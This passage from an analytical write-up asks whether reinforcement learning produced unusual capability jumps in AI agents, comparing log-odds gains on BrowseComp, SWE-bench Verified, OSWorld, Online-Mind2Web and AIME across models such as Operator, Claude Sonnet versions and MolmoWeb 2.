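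The upgrade to Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 0.65 in log-odds in four months, or 0.16 a month. Between that upgrade and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain averaged 0.14 a month. Progress looks steady, with no sign of a break when reasoning models arrived. DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answers without long reasoning.

These comparisons are uncertain because scores can depend on the harness. Anthropic measured 49% with a simple harness that let the model run commands and edit files. Princeton's page lists the same model at 38.0% in a different harness, from a single run. The gap is 0.45 in log-odds, more than two-thirds of the gain between the two Sonnet versions.

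Reinforcement learning could still have contributed to a steady trend. Anthropic has not disclosed how it trained the upgraded model, and a developer that adds some reinforcement learning to every release would produce a smooth curve. SWE-bench Verified scores are therefore good evidence against a sudden jump in coding ability, but they don't show what caused the progress.

### Operator and MolmoWeb 2 in computer use

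OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, ten days before it launched deep research. Operator's model views screenshots and uses a virtual mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports a score of 38.1% on OSWorld, which tests the use of a full operating system. The previous best was 22.0%, and humans score 72.4%. The gain over the previous best is 0.78 in log-odds.

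On web tasks, the size of the gain depends on which earlier agent it is measured against. Operator's model scored 58.1% on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites. That was 21.9 points above the best earlier general agent that worked from the screen with a mouse and keyboard (36.2%), but only 1 point above the best earlier agent built specifically for browsing (57.1%).

We know more about the base model for OpenAI's computer-use agent than about the one for deep research. According to InfoQ (2025), OpenAI derived the agent's model from GPT-4o and trained it further to use buttons and menus. But OpenAI did not publish an OSWorld score for GPT-4o before that training. The agent's score also rose when it could take more steps, so comparing it with the older record does not separate the effect of training from that of test-time compute.

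Later scores make Operator's gain look less unusual. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports 61.4% on OSWorld, up from 42.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 four months earlier. That is also a gain of 0.78 in log-odds, so an ordinary model update matched Operator's gain within the year.

MolmoWeb 2 provides a cleaner before-and-after comparison. Ai2 released this family of web agents in December 2026, in three sizes from 4 to 27 billion parameters (Wiggers, 2026, *Introducing MolmoWeb 2*). The news site Gigazine reports that reinforcement learning raised the largest model's score on Online-Mind2Web, a test on live websites, from 64.8% to 75.3%. That is a gain of 0.50 in log-odds, between the gains of the first DR Tulu (0.32) and DR Tulu 2 (0.78).

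The first MolmoWeb was trained on recorded browsing by people and programs, without reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder. Ai2's *MolmoWeb 8B* reports that it scored 35.3% on the same test. So about 70% of the total rise from 35.3% to 75.3%, measured in log-odds, came before the reinforcement learning stage. The larger model explains some of that earlier gain of 1.2 in log-odds, but at the rates found for search agents, going from 8 to 27 billion parameters would add only 0.2 to 0.5.

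### How BrowseComp compares

| Case | Jump in log-odds | Same base tested before and after? | Earlier trend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search: o1 to deep research, BrowseComp | 2.27, or about 1 to 1.5 after corrections | not known | no |
| Mathematics: DeepSeek-R1-Zero, AIME 2024 | 2.95 | yes | no, but the untrained base is a better control |
| Coding: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its upgrade, SWE-bench Verified | 0.65 | not known | yes, and later progress kept close to it |
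| Computer use: Operator, OSWorld | 0.78 | base known, but no score before training | one earlier record |
| Computer use: MolmoWeb 2, Online-Mind2Web | 0.50 | yes | one earlier model |

R1-Zero is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a large jump, because its jump is larger than the one on BrowseComp and the base model stayed the same. The trend in earlier scores matters less for R1-Zero. Such a trend helps estimate how a model would have scored without the training, and here the base model's score shows where the training began.

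But R1-Zero wrote one long answer to each problem and never had to act, see the result and choose again, so its gain is evidence about reinforcement learning on reasoning, the kind of training behind o1. For agents that use tools over many steps, the cleanest comparisons are MolmoWeb 2 and DR Tulu 2, and their gains are well under half of BrowseComp's raw jump. The BrowseComp jump is the largest for any agent in the table, but it also has one of the weakest controls.

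### Why search might jump more than coding

Search answers are easy to check, which makes them suitable for reinforcement learning. This may have helped search improve, but it can't by itself explain why search improved more than coding, because coding has automatic tests and mathematics has exact answers. The time each check takes might explain the difference. DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on software tasks because evaluating each attempt took so long, and that R1 therefore showed no huge improvement over DeepSeek-V3 on them. But this is one company's account of its own training, and search attempts on the live web can be slow too. None of the work covered here compares a model's gains from equal amounts of training in search and coding.

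Another explanation is that pretraining data contains few records of long searches, because people rarely write down the pages that didn't help them. Programmers publish much more of their work, including the bug reports and fixes from which SWE-bench was made. A base model would therefore start with some skill in coding and almost none in long searches, leaving more search skill for later training to add.

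Developers have tested part of this idea, and the AgentFounder results suggest that adding records of agents' work to pretraining helps. They have not tested whether the scarcity of such records made the jump in search larger, and the other fields give mixed support. DeepSeek believes that its base model had read many worked solutions, some written by OpenAI's models, yet mathematics had the largest jump of all. In computer use, *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious shortage of varied and reliable training data and reconstructs examples from tutorial videos to address it, yet Operator's jump was much smaller than deep research's.

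The best-tested explanation is that early models gave up too soon, sometimes after one or two searches. In experiments, models scored higher when training, instructions or harnesses made them continue. Coding agents were already persistent by the time deep research appeared, so they had less to gain from more persistence. In Anthropic's tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some tasks took more than 100 turns, and the model corrected itself more often than older models did.

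However, persistence in one field does not guarantee it in another. Claude Sonnet 4, a later model, stopped after about nine searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus. The reason may be that code gives clearer feedback. In Anthropic's worked example, the model writes a small script that reproduces the bug, edits the code and runs the script again to see whether the bug is still there. A search that finds nothing doesn't show whether the agent is close to the answer or looking in the wrong place. This explanation is plausible but untested. Training methods may also have matured earlier in coding, since Chen and colleagues modelled DR Tulu 2's simulated search environments on existing methods for building practice tasks for coding agents.

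Some of the difference may come from how the test questions were selected rather than from learning. OpenAI kept only BrowseComp questions that GPT-4o failed, while reviewers of SWE-bench Verified kept tasks they judged solvable. GPT-4o therefore started at about 1% on BrowseComp and 30% on SWE-bench Verified. On BrowseComp-ZH, which had a weaker filter, deep research scored 0.60 higher than o1 in log-odds, slightly less than the 0.65 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained in coding from a single upgrade.
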